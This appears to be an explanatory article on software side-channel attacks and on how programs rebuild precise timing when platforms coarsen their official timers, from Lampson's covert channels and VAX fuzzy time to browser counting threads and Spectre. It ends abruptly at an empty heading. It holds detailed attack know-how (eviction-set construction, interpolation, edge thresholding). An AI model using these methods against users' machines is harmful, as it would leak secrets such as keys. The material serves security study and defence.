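# Timing without a clock: how sandboxed software measures time when official timers are restricted

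## What a clock does in a side-channel attack

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from the by-products of a computation, such as its running time or power use. It works even if the program under attack has no errors. For a long time, people carried out these attacks with measuring equipment and physical access to a device, but software can do it too. A program running on the same computer as its victim can time its own operations, and those times depend partly on what the victim has just done. The differences are often smaller than 0.1 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), or 100 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second). Measuring them requires a precise clock, so the makers of web browsers and cloud platforms have made the clocks available to untrusted programs less precise or withheld them.

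An *official timer* is any clock that a platform provides on purpose. Browsers have performance.now(), and x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, have rdtsc, an instruction that reads a very fast counter. How much a platform gains by restricting these timers depends on what the clock contributes to an attack.

### What a sandbox promises and what it shares

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that the machine's owner has no reason to trust. *Software-based Side-Channel Attacks and Defenses in Restricted Environments* (Schwarz, 2019) uses JavaScript as its main case. Because a script starts as soon as someone opens a web page, JavaScript gives it no memory addresses and no direct access to the operating system. Virtual machines and containers similarly isolate cloud customers who share physical servers. In each case, the restrictions cover what a program may read, write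 and call, but not how long those actions take.

That omission matters because the programs still share hardware. Two programs on one processor core share its small, fast caches. Programs on different cores of a chip often share the largest cache, and every program on the machine uses the same system bus and main memory. Programs also share a software cache, in which the operating system keeps recently used pieces of files in memory to avoid slow disk reads. Schwarz and his co-workers mounted cache attacks on it as well. Giving every sandbox its own machine would end the sharing, but cloud computing is cheap because programs share machines.

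Schwarz lists three requirements for a side-channel attack. The attacker and victim must share some component, the state of that component must change with the data it handles, and the attacker must have a way to infer that state. Restricting clocks makes the third requirement harder to meet but doesn't affect the other two. Keeping the attacker and victim apart would prevent the first from being met, which is why *co-location*, meaning that both run on the same physical machine or in the same process, matters so much.

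When the victim unintentionally leaks information through the shared component, that component is a *side channel*. Two programs that are forbidden to communicate can also use it deliberately to exchange data, which makes it a *covert channel*. Schwarz and his colleagues used a covert channel to run an SSH session, an encrypted remote login, between two virtual machines at Amazon with the processor cache as the only medium.

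### Hits, misses and three ways to use them

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data so that the processor doesn't have to wait for main memory (DRAM). An access is a *hit* if the data is in the cache and a *miss* if the processor has to look further. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives typical delays of about 4 processor cycles for the first-level cache, 10 for the second, 40 for the third and 200 (roughly 100 ns) for main memory. Measurements on a current AMD server processor in *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) agree fairly well, at about 4 cycles for the first level, 7 to 18 for the second and 23 to 50 for the third. The typical figures imply two cycles per nanosecond, so a third-level hit takes about 20 ns and a miss about 100 ns.

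Cache boundaries are sharper on some processors than on others. *NVIDIA Vera* (2026), a comparison of server chips, found that the delay jumped at each boundary on the AMD and Intel processors but rose gradually on NVIDIA's, because the chip had fetched data before the program requested it. Such prefetching can make a cache miss look like a hit.

*PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes the three phases that cache attacks usually have. The attacker puts the cache into a known state, lets the victim run, and then probes the cache to find out what changed. The attacker normally uses the clock during the probe.

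Flush+Reload is the most precise of the common methods. It needs memory that the attacker and victim share, such as a single copy of a software library. The attacker uses a special instruction to remove one *cache line*, a block of typically 64 bytes, from the cache, waits, and then times a load from the same address. A fast load means that the victim used the line in the meantime. Yarom and Falkner (2013), in *Flush+Reload*, timed 100,000 loads from the first-level cache and 100,000 from memory on an Intel desktop computer. Nearly all the cache loads took 44 cycles, including the overhead of the timing code, and over 98 percent of the memory loads took between 270 and 290. No memory load took less than 200 cycles, so a single threshold was enough to distinguish the two.

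Yarom and Falkner attacked the encryption program GnuPG, which at the time decrypted by processing a secret number bit by bit. It did a squaring for every bit, and also a multiplication if the bit was 1. They could follow this sequence by watching which pieces of code entered the cache. Observing a single signature or decryption in a neighbouring virtual machine gave them, on average, 96.7 percent of the key bits. They ran these tests on otherwise idle machines in a laboratory.

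Prime+Probe works without shared memory. A cache is divided into *sets*, each with room for a fixed number of lines, and the address of a piece of data determines its set. The attacker fills one set with its own data, lets the victim run, and times a second pass over that data. If the pass is slow, the victim has loaded something into the same set and pushed the attacker's data out. The attacker learns which set the victim used but not which line. Liu, Yarom and colleagues, in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, carried out the attack on the last-level cache, which cores share, so they could attack from another core and another virtual machine.

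Evict+Reload combines the two. The attacker removes a shared line from the cache by loading enough other data into its set, then reloads the line and times the load, as in Flush+Reload. Evicting the line this way helps in a browser, where JavaScript has no flush instruction.

Prime+Probe and Evict+Reload both depend on finding data that lands in the right cache set. *Theory and Practice of Finding Eviction Sets* (Vila, Köpf and Morales, 2018) defines an *eviction set* for an address as a collection of other addresses, enough of which fall into the same cache set to fill it. A program cannot look these addresses up, because it does not know where its data lies in physical memory. Each set in the paper's example cache has twelve places. With ordinary memory pages, a well-chosen candidate falls into the right set with probability 1/128, so an attacker needs about 1,500 candidates to expect twelve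 useful ones. If the program controls none of the address bits that matter, the probability drops to 1/8,192 and the attacker needs about 98,000 candidates.

The attacker then also needs a clock to weed out the useless candidates. The basic test is to load the target, load the candidates, and time a second load of the target. If that load is slow, the candidates displaced the target. Vila and colleagues note that the test works if the program has a clock precise enough to distinguish a hit from a miss. A coarse clock therefore hinders the attacker during preparation, before the victim has done anything of interest.

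This preparation can take a lot of work in a public cloud. Providers commonly switch off memory sharing between customers and keep different customers off the same core at the same time, which rules out Flush+Reload and leaves the last-level cache as the target. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, attacked a container on Google Cloud Run, where programs may stay on one machine for only a few minutes. The most common type of processor there has 57,344 last-level sets. They estimated that earlier methods would need at least 14.6 hours to build eviction sets for all of them amid noise from other customers' programs, while their own method took 2.4 minutes on average. Once the attacker was on the same machine as a victim running vulnerable signature code, the complete attack took about 19 seconds and recovered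 a median of 81 percent of the bits of a secret number used in signing. This evidence suggests that Amazon's security documentation was too confident in dismissing such attacks as impractical.

With Spectre, the same timing step can expose data that a program never deliberately accesses. When a processor reaches a branch, a point where the program can go one of two ways, the value that decides the direction may still be on its way from memory. The processor predicts the direction and continues, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) found in *Spectre Attacks* that the discarded work leaves a trace in the cache. In their main example, a program checks that a requested position lies inside an array before it reads there. The attacker sends valid requests until the processor expects the check to succeed, then requests a position outside the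 array where a secret byte lies. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the byte and uses its value to select one of 256 places in a second array. It then discards the results, but the line from that place stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest read reveals the byte's value. The attacker needs this measurement, or a substitute for it, to recover the secret. The researchers' unoptimised native program read about 10 kilobytes a second, and a JavaScript version read private memory from the Chrome process that ran it, although Chrome had already made its official timer less accurate.

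### A clock that ticks every 100 microseconds

A clock's usefulness for such measurements depends on its resolution and jitter. *Resolution* is the smallest step by which its reading can change. *Jitter* is random variation in the clock or the measurement, and platforms sometimes add it as a defence.

Whether a clock is too coarse depends on the delay being measured. Hornetz and colleagues note that ordinary programs on Apple's M1 processor can read only a 24 MHz counter, which ticks every 42 ns. A 20 ns cache hit crosses at most one tick and a 100 ns miss crosses at least two, so a single measurement can still tell them apart. It could not reliably distinguish hits in two neighbouring cache levels, which differ by only a few nanoseconds.

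Now let the clock tick every 100 µs, or 100,000 ns. Almost every measurement reads zero, whether it was a hit or a miss. But suppose that each trial starts at a random moment within the tick. An operation shorter than the tick crosses a tick boundary with a probability equal to its duration divided by the length of the tick:

- a hit: 20 / 100,000 = 0.0002
- a miss: 100 / 100,000 = 0.001

The attacker can count crossings. If *N* trials all have the same outcome, hits produce about 0.0002*N* crossings and misses about 0.001*N*. The counts scatter by roughly the square root of their expected value, so the gap of 0.0008*N* has to outgrow that scatter. Asking for two standard deviations on each side gives

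0.0008*N* = 2(√(0.0002*N*) + √(0.001*N*)),

and hence *N* of about 13,000. The exact number depends on how many mistakes the attacker will accept. The table gives the error rates for a simple rule that declares a miss once the count reaches a cut-off.

| Trials | Expected crossings, hit | Expected crossings, miss | Cut-off | Hits taken for misses | Misses taken for hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
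| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

So about ten to twenty thousand trials recover a difference more than a thousand times smaller than the clock's step. The average reading also converges on the true duration, since 0.001 times 100 µs is 100 ns. At one trial per tick, ten thousand trials take a second. That is a short time for an attack on a secret key that stays the same for months, provided the attacker can make the victim repeat the operation. Every trial needs a freshly prepared cache and another run of the victim, because the timed load brings the line into the cache and so erases the trace of what the victim did. A victim that performs the operation once, or limits how often others may request it, does not give the attacker ten thousand trials.

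This calculation depends on trials starting at random moments. If every trial started exactly 10 µs after a tick, the hit would end at 10.02 µs and the miss at 10.1 µs. The next tick would still be almost 90 µs away, so the clock would measure zero for both, and the average of a million trials would also be zero. Averaging removes noise, but it also needs some noise to vary the readings. As Hornetz and colleagues note more generally, averaging cannot by itself recover a difference that always maps to the same timer value.

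A single trial is enough, however, if it starts between 20 and 100 ns before a tick, because every hit then finishes before the tick and every miss after it. This window is only 0.08 percent of the interval between ticks, but an attacker who can start the trial within it doesn't need to average over many trials. Jitter makes this harder by moving the ticks unpredictably. But that movement also varies the time between a fixed start and the next tick, which makes averaging useful again. This kind of jitter therefore increases the number of trials needed without necessarily making the measurement impossible.

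The attacker can also let delays add up over many accesses before reading the clock. A hit and a miss differ by 80 ns, so the difference adds up to one 100 µs tick after 1,250 accesses. That many hits in a row take 25 µs, and that many misses take 125 µs. If the run starts just after a tick, the clock doesn't advance during the hits and advances once during the misses. If it starts at a random time, the result is less certain, because the 25 µs run still crosses a tick boundary one time in four.

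The copies are hard to obtain. Each access by the victim produces only one hit or miss, so an attacker who relies on plain repetition must make the victim act 1,250 times. A coarse clock therefore still has some value as a defence, especially for secrets that pass through the cache once. That protection lasts only as long as the attacker has nothing better than the official timer and the original delay.

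A program can get around that restriction in four ways. It can build an *implicit clock* from any regular or countable event, for example a *counting thread*, which keeps increasing a shared number while another thread reads it. It can use *amplification* to make one miss cause a delay long enough for a coarse clock to measure. It can use a *remote timer*, a clock on another machine or in another service, by sending messages to it. Or it can do without a clock through *timerless probing*, which compares two delays and produces an ordinary program value that depends on which was longer. Hornetz and colleagues do this by having two threads race to write to the same memory location.

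## Fuzzy clocks in multi-user computers and clouds, 1973 to 2011

Operating-system designers worried about such leaks long before browsers ran scripts. In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a user might want to run a program that somebody else had written and kept secret. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) called the user the customer and the program the service. He used "the confinement problem" to mean the problem of ensuring that the service cannot pass the customer's data to the program's owner. He pointed out that wrong answers from a service give the customer evidence for a claim, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

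A service can leak data in foreseeable ways, such as writing it to a file or sending it in a message. In Lampson's last, subtler example, the service varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory from disk. Another program running at the same time detects the machine getting faster or slower. Lampson granted that this channel would be noisy and perhaps very slow. But with a suitable code, any effect on performance, however small, is enough to get the message through reliably. He called routes like this one *covert channels*.

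Another of Lampson's examples already contains a home-made clock. Some systems do not let programs open a file for reading and writing at the same time, so two programs can use the file's state as a shared yes-or-no value. The sender and receiver use one file to carry the data and two more, which Lampson named sendclock and receiveclock, to signal when each is ready for the next step. Because they coordinate through these signals, neither program needs to know the time. Lampson classed this as a storage channel because the information is held in something the operating system stores.

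Complete isolation would solve the problem, but a program that isn't allowed to call anything else, even the operating system, is of little use. Lampson proposed instead letting the customer determine how the service's activity looks from outside. The operating system would enforce this by slowing the service down or adding spurious disk accesses. Since that could be inefficient, he also mentioned a more efficient option, tolerating some leakage but limiting its rate.

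In 1975, Steven Lipner replied with a proposal to show each program only a virtual time that depends on its own activity, according to Purdue University's lecture summary of his paper. Later deterministic systems took up this idea. Lipner doubted that it could work fully, because users also have a sense of time outside the system, and he expected an unreasonable loss of performance. A recollection on Multicians, a history site for the Multics time-sharing system, describes a channel that used page fetches to send short messages about as fast as electronic mail. The sender only read data it was allowed to see, and the receiver only read pages and the clock. An obvious response to consider was to forbid repeated clock readings or return false ones.

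### Wray's two clocks

That response assumes that the official timer is a program's only clock. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, proposed a more general model. As Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2016) restate it in *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times*, the attacker compares a *modulated clock*, which ticks faster or slower depending on the secret, with a *reference clock*, which ticks at a consistent rate. A clock here is any stream of events that the program can observe.

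A program can time a disk by requesting a block and repeatedly adding one to a number until the block arrives. Suppose it makes a million additions a second, and the disk takes 10 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) to return the block when no other program is using it and 20 ms when a second program is. The count reaches about 10,000 in the first case and about 20,000 in the second, so it reveals whether the second program was using the disk. The disk is the modulated clock and the loop is the reference clock. This works without reading a timer or knowing how many additions make a second, as long as the rate of addition stays the same.

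The disk can also serve as the reference if the secret affects how much processor time the program gets, because the loop then speeds up and slows down while the disk's speed stays the same. The program learns nothing only if the secret changes both rates by the same factor.

This is why removing the clock is an open-ended task. A system that withholds its official timer has removed one reference clock, but it would still have to find every other stream of events whose rate does not vary with the secret, including device interrupts, data arriving from a network and the program's own instructions. No system can take away a program's instructions and still run it. Designers also cannot rely on examining each stream separately, because a stream that is harmless in one channel may be the reference for another.

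Wray also questioned the traditional division between storage channels and timing channels. The disk-arm channel, which Marvin Schaefer had described earlier, fits neither class well. It uses a disk that serves all requests ahead of its moving arm before reversing direction. The sender leaves the arm moving inwards or outwards, and the receiver requests one block on each side of it. The block that arrives first reveals the direction. The information comes from a difference in delay, but the receiver sees only the order of arrival, so the channel is an early case of timerless probing.

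### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Wray worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, which was building a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer, and each could handle data of a different classification. Digital wanted it to meet the requirements of A1, the highest rating in the US government's scheme for trusted systems, and so had to deal with covert channels. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a fast one in the hardware, on a machine whose processors reach memory over a shared bus. In each millisecond, a hostile program with access to secret data either floods the bus with requests, to send a 1, or makes none, to send a 0. A program on another processor makes requests constantly and counts how many complete, with a low count meaning 1. This gives 1,000 bits a second, and Wei-Ming Hu, also of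 Digital, reported a higher rate.

Hu's countermeasure, *fuzzy time*, makes every clock available to a program noisy. The kernel intercepts all events that could act as a reference clock, such as timer interrupts, signals that a disk operation has finished, and data that a device writes directly into memory. It holds these events and delivers them together at the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals. Outgoing requests also wait for a tick. The kernel keeps the official time to a millisecond but updates the program's copy only at a tick, rounded to the nearest tenth of a second.

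Each interval lasts 1 to 19 ms, with a mean of 10 ms. Gray gives a mean of 20 ms for the clock visible to the receiving program, which fits a scheme in which ticks for incoming and outgoing events alternate.

A program with only one thread cannot get around this with a counting loop. The loop from the disk example works because the processor can count while the disk is busy. When the program waits for its own memory request, the loop stops too, so the program needs an outside event to measure the wait, and fuzzy time covers those events. A second thread on another processor could keep counting, and fuzzy time would do little to prevent this if the two threads could share memory freely.

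Fuzzy time lowers the rate of the bus channel in two ways. The receiver gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000 or more, and the sender cannot tell when a reading begins or ends, because every processor has its own independent random clock. The two programs could send more bits per reading by using many levels of bus traffic instead of two, but the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. To get back to 1,000 bits a second, each of the 50 readings would have to carry 20 bits, so the receiver would have to distinguish about a million levels. Hu also found that the randomness made most attempts to use many levels impractical.

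Digital's team wrote a sender and a receiver, ran them on the real system and measured a transfer rate of less than 10 bits a second. Fuzzy time used 5 to 6 percent of processor capacity in benchmarks with several programs running. That is a small loss for a hundredfold reduction in the transfer rate, though Gray objected that the benchmark figure covers only throughput. Fuzzy time also delays each disk request until a tick and the reply until another, so a database that makes many small requests could respond much more slowly. Real-time programs may be unable to use such a clock.

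Gray found other drawbacks in the design. Each tick needs a random number with 18,001 possible values, which amounts to more than 1,400 random bits a second, and the designers accepted a weaker random number generator to supply them. An attacker who can predict the intervals, or work them out afterwards, undoes much of the protection. Shared memory is also a problem, because the receiver can signal each of its ticks by writing to memory that the sender can read, which synchronises the two again. The team planned to blur the timing of such reads, but Digital cancelled the project before the kernel had shared memory between virtual machines.

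### How much gets through the noise

The figure of 10 bits a second was the speed of the best attack that the team had tried. As Gray pointed out, it shows that the channel can carry at least that much, and the designers needed to know the most it could carry. Information theory calls this maximum the *capacity* of the channel. For the bus under fuzzy time, Gray defined it as

C = lim (*t* → ∞) C_t, with C_t = (1000/*t*) · max I(X_t ; Y_t).

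Here X_t is everything the sender does in *t* milliseconds and Y_t is everything the receiver observes. The mutual information, I, is the average number of bits the observations reveal about the sender's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose its actions.

Gray could not calculate it because what the receiver detects in one millisecond depends on when its last tick came, so the analysis has to cover whole sequences. Even if the sender only floods the bus or leaves it alone in each millisecond, there are 2^100 possible sequences in a tenth of a second, more than 10^30. Hu had told him that the team also believed the problem was intractable.

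Later the same year, in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, Gray (1993) showed how to calculate an upper bound on the channel's capacity. The capacity depends on assumptions about the attackers' environment. It is at least as high under the weakest assumption Gray considered as under the others, and the calculation is manageable in that case. He calculated the bound for realistic systems and a range of fuzzy-time settings. Such a bound may be well above what an attacker can achieve, but it doesn't depend on how inventive the testers were.

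Trostle (1993) modelled a whole fuzzy-time system and found a covert channel of roughly 50 bits a second, or one bit per tick at Digital's mean interval of 20 ms. He suggested redesigning the scheduler, among other measures, to close or reduce the channels he analysed. Digital had measured only particular attacks on the bus, so the two results are compatible, but Trostle's shows that 10 bits a second was not a safe figure for the whole system.

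Fuzzy time protected bulk data much better than it protected keys, because a key is short enough to leak quickly even at a low rate. Leaking a megabyte of documents takes a little over two hours at 1,000 bits a second and more than nine days at 10. A 56-bit key, the length used by the standard US cipher of the period, takes less than six seconds at 10 bits a second and just over one second at 50.

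Gray's alternative left the clock accurate and reduced the contention. In his *probabilistic partitioning*, a random bit every 10 ms determines whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take turns in fixed slots. Nothing leaks while they take turns. With 100 distinguishable traffic levels, the channel's capacity is just under 700 bits a second if the processors always compete, and it falls almost linearly to zero as they compete less often. A limit of 10 bits a second would therefore allow ordinary competition only about 1.5 percent of the time. Each processor could then use little more than its fixed share of the bus, even when the others were idle. The method also needs special hardware and closes only this channel, while fuzzy time works in software and slows all of them. Gray thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea, but that Hu had not spelled out its drawbacks.

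### Coarser time in a rented virtual machine

Cloud computing brought the problem back on a larger scale. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen (Short Paper)*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) asked whether fuzzy time could work in the cloud. Xen is a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The obstacle was the rdtsc instruction, which reads a count of processor cycles and so gives any program a far finer clock than the VAX kernel had allowed.

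A hypervisor can intercept the instruction and supply its own value. This already had a use unrelated to security. Without it, according to the Xen Project's *xen-tscmode* documentation, a virtual machine that moves from a 3 GHz server to a 1.5 GHz one may measure intervals wrongly by a factor of two. Vattikonda and his co-authors used this control to make the counter substantially coarser. They examined how coarse they could make it and how the change affected the system's usability, and concluded that the approach was feasible on x86 machines under Xen.

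They left three questions open: which other sources of fine-grained time a virtual machine has, which noise distribution would hurt attackers most and legitimate users least, and how fine a clock a cache attack needs.

Shacham and Keaton Mowery later advised the developers of Tor Browser, a browser built for anonymity, on the choice of noise. According to the Tor Project's *Improve Time Resolution Defense*, plain rounding fails because a program can run a loop of predictable speed to work out how much time has passed since the clock's last step. A test recovered the time to within about 1 to 5 ms from a clock with 100 ms steps. The proposed remedy keeps the step size fixed but randomizes the wait before each step. Kohlbrenner and Shacham built a fuller version of fuzzy time into Firefox as Fuzzyfox.

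In *On-Demand Time Blurring to Support Side-Channel Defense*, Liu, Gao and Reiter gave evidence of how fine a clock attacks need. They also changed the cycle counter under Xen, setting its lowest bits to zero. Removing *n* bits gives a clock with steps of 2^*n* cycles. They tested two covert channels, removing up to 8 bits for one through the last-level cache and up to 14 for one through the memory bus. In both, accuracy fell steeply beyond a certain point and soon approached 50 percent, the same as guessing. Removing eight bits makes a step of 256 cycles, close to the gap of a little over 200 cycles that Yarom and Falkner measured between cache hits and memory loads. Encryption libraries, web servers and file servers ran with virtually no loss of speed.

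However, those receivers used no error correction, and their only clock was the cycle counter. A longer experiment could average many readings, as the calculation for the 100 µs clock showed. A customer who rents a virtual machine with two processors can also run a counting thread, which the single-threaded program on the VAX could not do. The thread keeps counting at full speed no matter how many bits the hypervisor removes from rdtsc.

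## Browsers coarsen their clocks and web pages build new ones, 2015 to 2017

To attack a personal computer through its cache, an attacker used to need a program installed on it. *The Spy in the Sandbox* (Oren, Kemerlis and colleagues, 2015) showed that a web page was enough. The victim only had to open a page containing something the attacker controlled, such as an advertisement. A script in it could then observe other tabs, other programs and even other virtual machines on the same computer. The attack required a browser with a high-resolution official timer and a recent Intel processor, which the researchers estimated was in more than 80 percent of PCs sold after 2011.

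### A cache attack in JavaScript

The script used Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, so it had to build eviction sets without memory addresses, which JavaScript does not expose. It began with an 8-megabyte array, large enough to displace nearly everything in the cache. The script read the array and timed an access to a target. Then it read the array again without one randomly chosen page and timed another access to the target. If the access was now much faster, the missing page had been helping to evict the target, so the script put the page back. Otherwise it discarded the page. On a processor with twelve places per cache set, it repeated this until twelve pages were left.

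Each time the script succeeded, it mapped 64 cache sets, because a 4,096-byte page holds 64 neighbouring cache lines and the other lines in the twelve pages collide in the same way. In Firefox on a Mac, it mapped more than a quarter of the cache in 30 seconds and more than half in a minute.

The script still couldn't match cache sets to activities, so the researchers recorded cache activity while the computer was idle and again while they moved the mouse or sent network requests. They then looked for sets that were active only during the movement or the requests. With these sets, the script detected and distinguished mouse movements outside the browser window and downloads by a separate program. It took 500 samples a second, too few to count individual network packets. The paper shows that the tracking worked by comparing the detections with a log of the real events, but it gives no error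 rates, so readers can't judge how reliable the tracking was.

In a speed test, a native program encoded data in its memory accesses and a script in Firefox read the data. The nominal rate was about 320 kilobits per second, or about 8 kilobits per second when the browser ran inside a virtual machine.

All of this relied on performance.now(). Oren and colleagues measured a gap of about 50 ns between a hit and a miss in JavaScript. Safari's timer on the Mac had nanosecond resolution, which was fine enough, but Internet Explorer's clock advanced in steps of 0.8 µs and Chrome's in steps of 1 µs. For those browsers, the script repeated each access many times while building eviction sets. It couldn't repeat the victim's accesses, but a program that runs a piece of code usually touches several neighbouring cache sets at once. The attack worked with a microsecond clock as long as at least 20 of the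 64 sets in a page showed a miss, since 20 delays of 50 ns add up to about 1 µs.

The same arithmetic may explain why a slightly coarser clock looked like an adequate defence. Even if all 64 sets miss, the delay is only 3.2 µs, less than one tick of a 5 µs clock. Oren and colleagues thought a coarser timer would make the attack harder, but pointed out that developers of games, music software and telemedicine needed precise time. They also suggested that the browser could ask for the user's consent before giving a page the fine timer, or watch for scripts that access memory in the pattern of an attack.

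Browser makers chose the coarser timer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, recommended a resolution of 5 µs. Firefox, which had offered one nanosecond up to version 36, moved to 5 µs, as did Chrome and Safari. Tor Browser moved to 100 ms in May 2015. Kohlbrenner and Shacham describe that change as a measure against fingerprinting, which identifies visitors by the characteristics of their computers, so it was not a direct response to the cache attack. Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues later confirmed in *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* (2017) that the original attack no longer worked in browsers of the time.

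### Time between two ticks

Chrome rounded the precise time down to a multiple of 5 µs. The clock still ticked regularly, so a script could use a loop to measure time between ticks, a technique called *clock-edge interpolation*.

Suppose that a loop step takes 5 ns and the clock ticks every 5 µs. The script first counts how many steps fit between two ticks, and finds 1,000. It then waits for a tick, runs the event it wants to time, and counts steps until the next tick. If 400 steps fit, 400 × 5 ns = 2 µs were left when the event ended. The event therefore took 5 − 2 = 3 µs, although the official timer showed no change while it ran. If the clock advances during the event, the script adds the full ticks. With *g* for the length of a tick, *L* for the number of steps in a whole tick and *R* for the number left after the event,

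duration = full ticks + *g* · (*L* − *R*) / *L*.

The method works as long as every step takes the same time, even if that time is not known in advance. Unlike averaging random crossings, it does not need many repetitions.

Real loop steps take longer than 5 ns because the script has to read the clock at each step to see whether it has ticked. Kohlbrenner and Shacham tested the technique in a version of Firefox that let them set the tick length, and averaged 100 runs for each result. All event times below are in microseconds.

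| Length of a tick | Loop steps per tick | Event of 3 | Event of 30 | Event of 298 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µs | 94 | 4 | 32 | 304 |
| 100 µs | 1,965 | 11 | 27 | 299 |
| 1 ms | 20,470 | 53 | 38 | 296 |
| 100 ms | 1,928,283 | 436 | 469 | 560 |

A step took about 50 ns at every setting. All three events were far shorter than Tor Browser's 100 ms tick. With that tick, the measured times were several hundred microseconds too long, but the events were still in the right order. With a 1 ms tick, the two shortest events were in the wrong order. Kohlbrenner and Shacham put the general gain for coarse clocks at two orders of magnitude or more. They also found that the technique often doesn't help with events shorter than a microsecond, such as a single cache miss.

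Schwarz and colleagues used interpolation to reach a resolution of about 500 ns in Firefox and Chrome, which was still too coarse to detect a single miss. They added a second technique, *edge thresholding*, which only determines which of two known operations took place. The script starts the operation on a tick and follows it with a fixed amount of extra work, or padding. If a hit takes 20 ns and a miss takes 100 ns, 988 loop steps of 5 ns make the hit run end after 4,960 ns, just before the 5 µs clock's next tick, and the miss run end after 5,040 ns, just after it. The official timer then reads 0 for a hit and 5 µs for a miss. To find the right padding, the script tries increasing amounts on operations of known speed.

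In a test with a 10 µs clock and two functions that differed by 0.9 µs, ordinary timing distinguished them in 13 percent of cases and edge thresholding did so in 82 percent. In the remaining cases, the slow function was mistaken for the fast one. The paper reports resolutions of 2 to 15 ns for this technique, depending on the browser. But its success rates are for a difference of 900 ns, more than ten times the gap between a cache hit and a miss, so they are weak evidence of how often a single attempt would detect that smaller gap.

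### Clocks made from events

Interpolation depends on the official timer, so it would stop working if a browser maker removed performance.now(). A page could still measure time using other things that happen at a steady rate. For example, a script can ask the browser to call it back at a set interval and count the calls. It can also start an animation that widens an invisible box steadily for a second, then read the box's width to tell how much time has passed.

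Kohlbrenner and Shacham found several clocks in media functions. They made a video that changes colour with every frame, so a script could use the current colour to work out how long the video had been playing. Browsers updated the picture 60 times a second, so this clock ticked about every 17 ms. They also gave a video a new subtitle every millisecond and checked which one was on display. A speech function in Firefox reported how long the computer had been speaking when the script interrupted it. A download could also serve as a clock if a cooperating server sent the file at a constant rate and the script counted the progress reports. The two researchers thought that many more such clocks existed.

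A page's JavaScript handles one event at a time, from start to finish. While the script is timing a memory access, it can't process a callback or a progress report, so the many clocks that depend on such events don't advance. Kohlbrenner and Shacham call these clocks *exiting*, because the script has to return control to the browser before they can advance. An *exitless* clock, such as the video frames, changes while the script is running. Cache attacks need an exitless clock. An exiting clock is enough for slower targets that finish outside the script, such as the drawing of a page element. Interpolation also makes many exiting clocks finer.

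Web workers, additional threads that a page can start, removed much of this limitation. Workers normally share no memory and communicate by messages. Schwarz and colleagues had two workers send a message back and forth and increment a counter at each exchange. The main script could run its measurement in the meantime and then request the current count.

### Counting threads

Messages take microseconds, but shared memory is much faster. SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that browser makers were still testing, gives several workers access to the same block of memory. One worker can act as a counting thread by repeatedly adding one to a number in that memory, which the main script reads before and after a memory access. If each addition takes 2 ns, a 20 ns cache hit lasts 10 counts and a 100 ns miss lasts 50. The readings add a roughly constant number of counts to each.

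Schwarz and colleagues compared their methods on one Intel laptop processor. They count ten methods, but the table has two rows for the message channel (a direct connection between two parts of a page), one without a worker and one with a worker. A dash means that the browser lacked the feature or that the researchers gave no value.

| Method | How it supplies time | Firefox 51 | Chrome 53 | Edge 38 | Tor Browser 6.0.4 |
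|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| performance.now() | official timer, for comparison | 5 µs | 5 µs | 1 µs | 100 ms |
| CSS animation | width of a growing box | 16 ms | 16 ms | 16 ms | 16 ms |
| setTimeout | repeated callbacks | 4 ms | 4 ms | 2 ms | 4 ms |
| setImmediate | callbacks without a minimum wait | – | – | 50 µs | – |
| postMessage | messages from the page to itself | 45 µs | 35 µs | 40 µs | 40 µs |
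| Sub worker | messages between a worker and its own worker | 20 µs | – | 50 µs | 15 µs |
| Broadcast channel | messages to all subscribed workers | 145 µs | – | – | 55 µs |
| Message channel | messages over a direct connection | 12 µs | 55 µs | 20 µs | 20 µs |
| Message channel in a worker | the same, outside the main thread | 75 µs | 100 µs | 20 µs | 30 µs |
| SharedArrayBuffer | counting thread | 2 ns | 15 ns | – | – |
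| Interpolation | loop steps between official ticks | 500 ns | 500 ns | 350 ns | 15 µs |
| Edge thresholding | padding up to an official tick | 2 ns | 15 ns | 10 ns | 2 ns |

The paper reports a gain over the official timer of three to four orders of magnitude in all major browsers and eight in Tor Browser. Its measurements support this for Firefox, where 5 µs divided by 2 ns is 2,500, and for Tor Browser, where the factor is 50 million. But the best factor is about 330 for Chrome and 100 for Edge. The Tor figure comes from edge thresholding, which compares operations but doesn't measure a duration. The best clock in Tor Browser that did measure durations had steps of 15 µs, nearly four orders of magnitude finer than the official timer but much too coarse for a single cache miss.

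With SharedArrayBuffer, Schwarz and colleagues could again distinguish cache hits from misses in a browser. In early 2017, Firefox had the feature only in its nightly test builds, and Chrome users had to enable it with a start-up option. The restored attack was therefore less of a threat to people with an ordinary browser than a warning about a feature headed for general release. One proposed defence would have kept threads that share memory on the same core, so that the counter could not run during the measurement. The researchers replied that message passing would still give a 15 µs clock. Extending the rule to all threads that communicate would make web workers nearly useless.

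A counting thread could also serve as a clock outside browsers, wherever a program couldn't read a cycle counter. Lipp and colleagues used one for cache attacks on ARM phones in 2016, as Schwarz and colleagues note. On PCs, Intel's SGX lets a program run part of its code in an *enclave*, a region of memory that even the operating system can't read. The first generation of SGX hardware didn't allow enclave code to read the cycle counter with rdtsc, but an attacker's enclave could run a second thread as its clock.

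### Out of a virtual machine without a network

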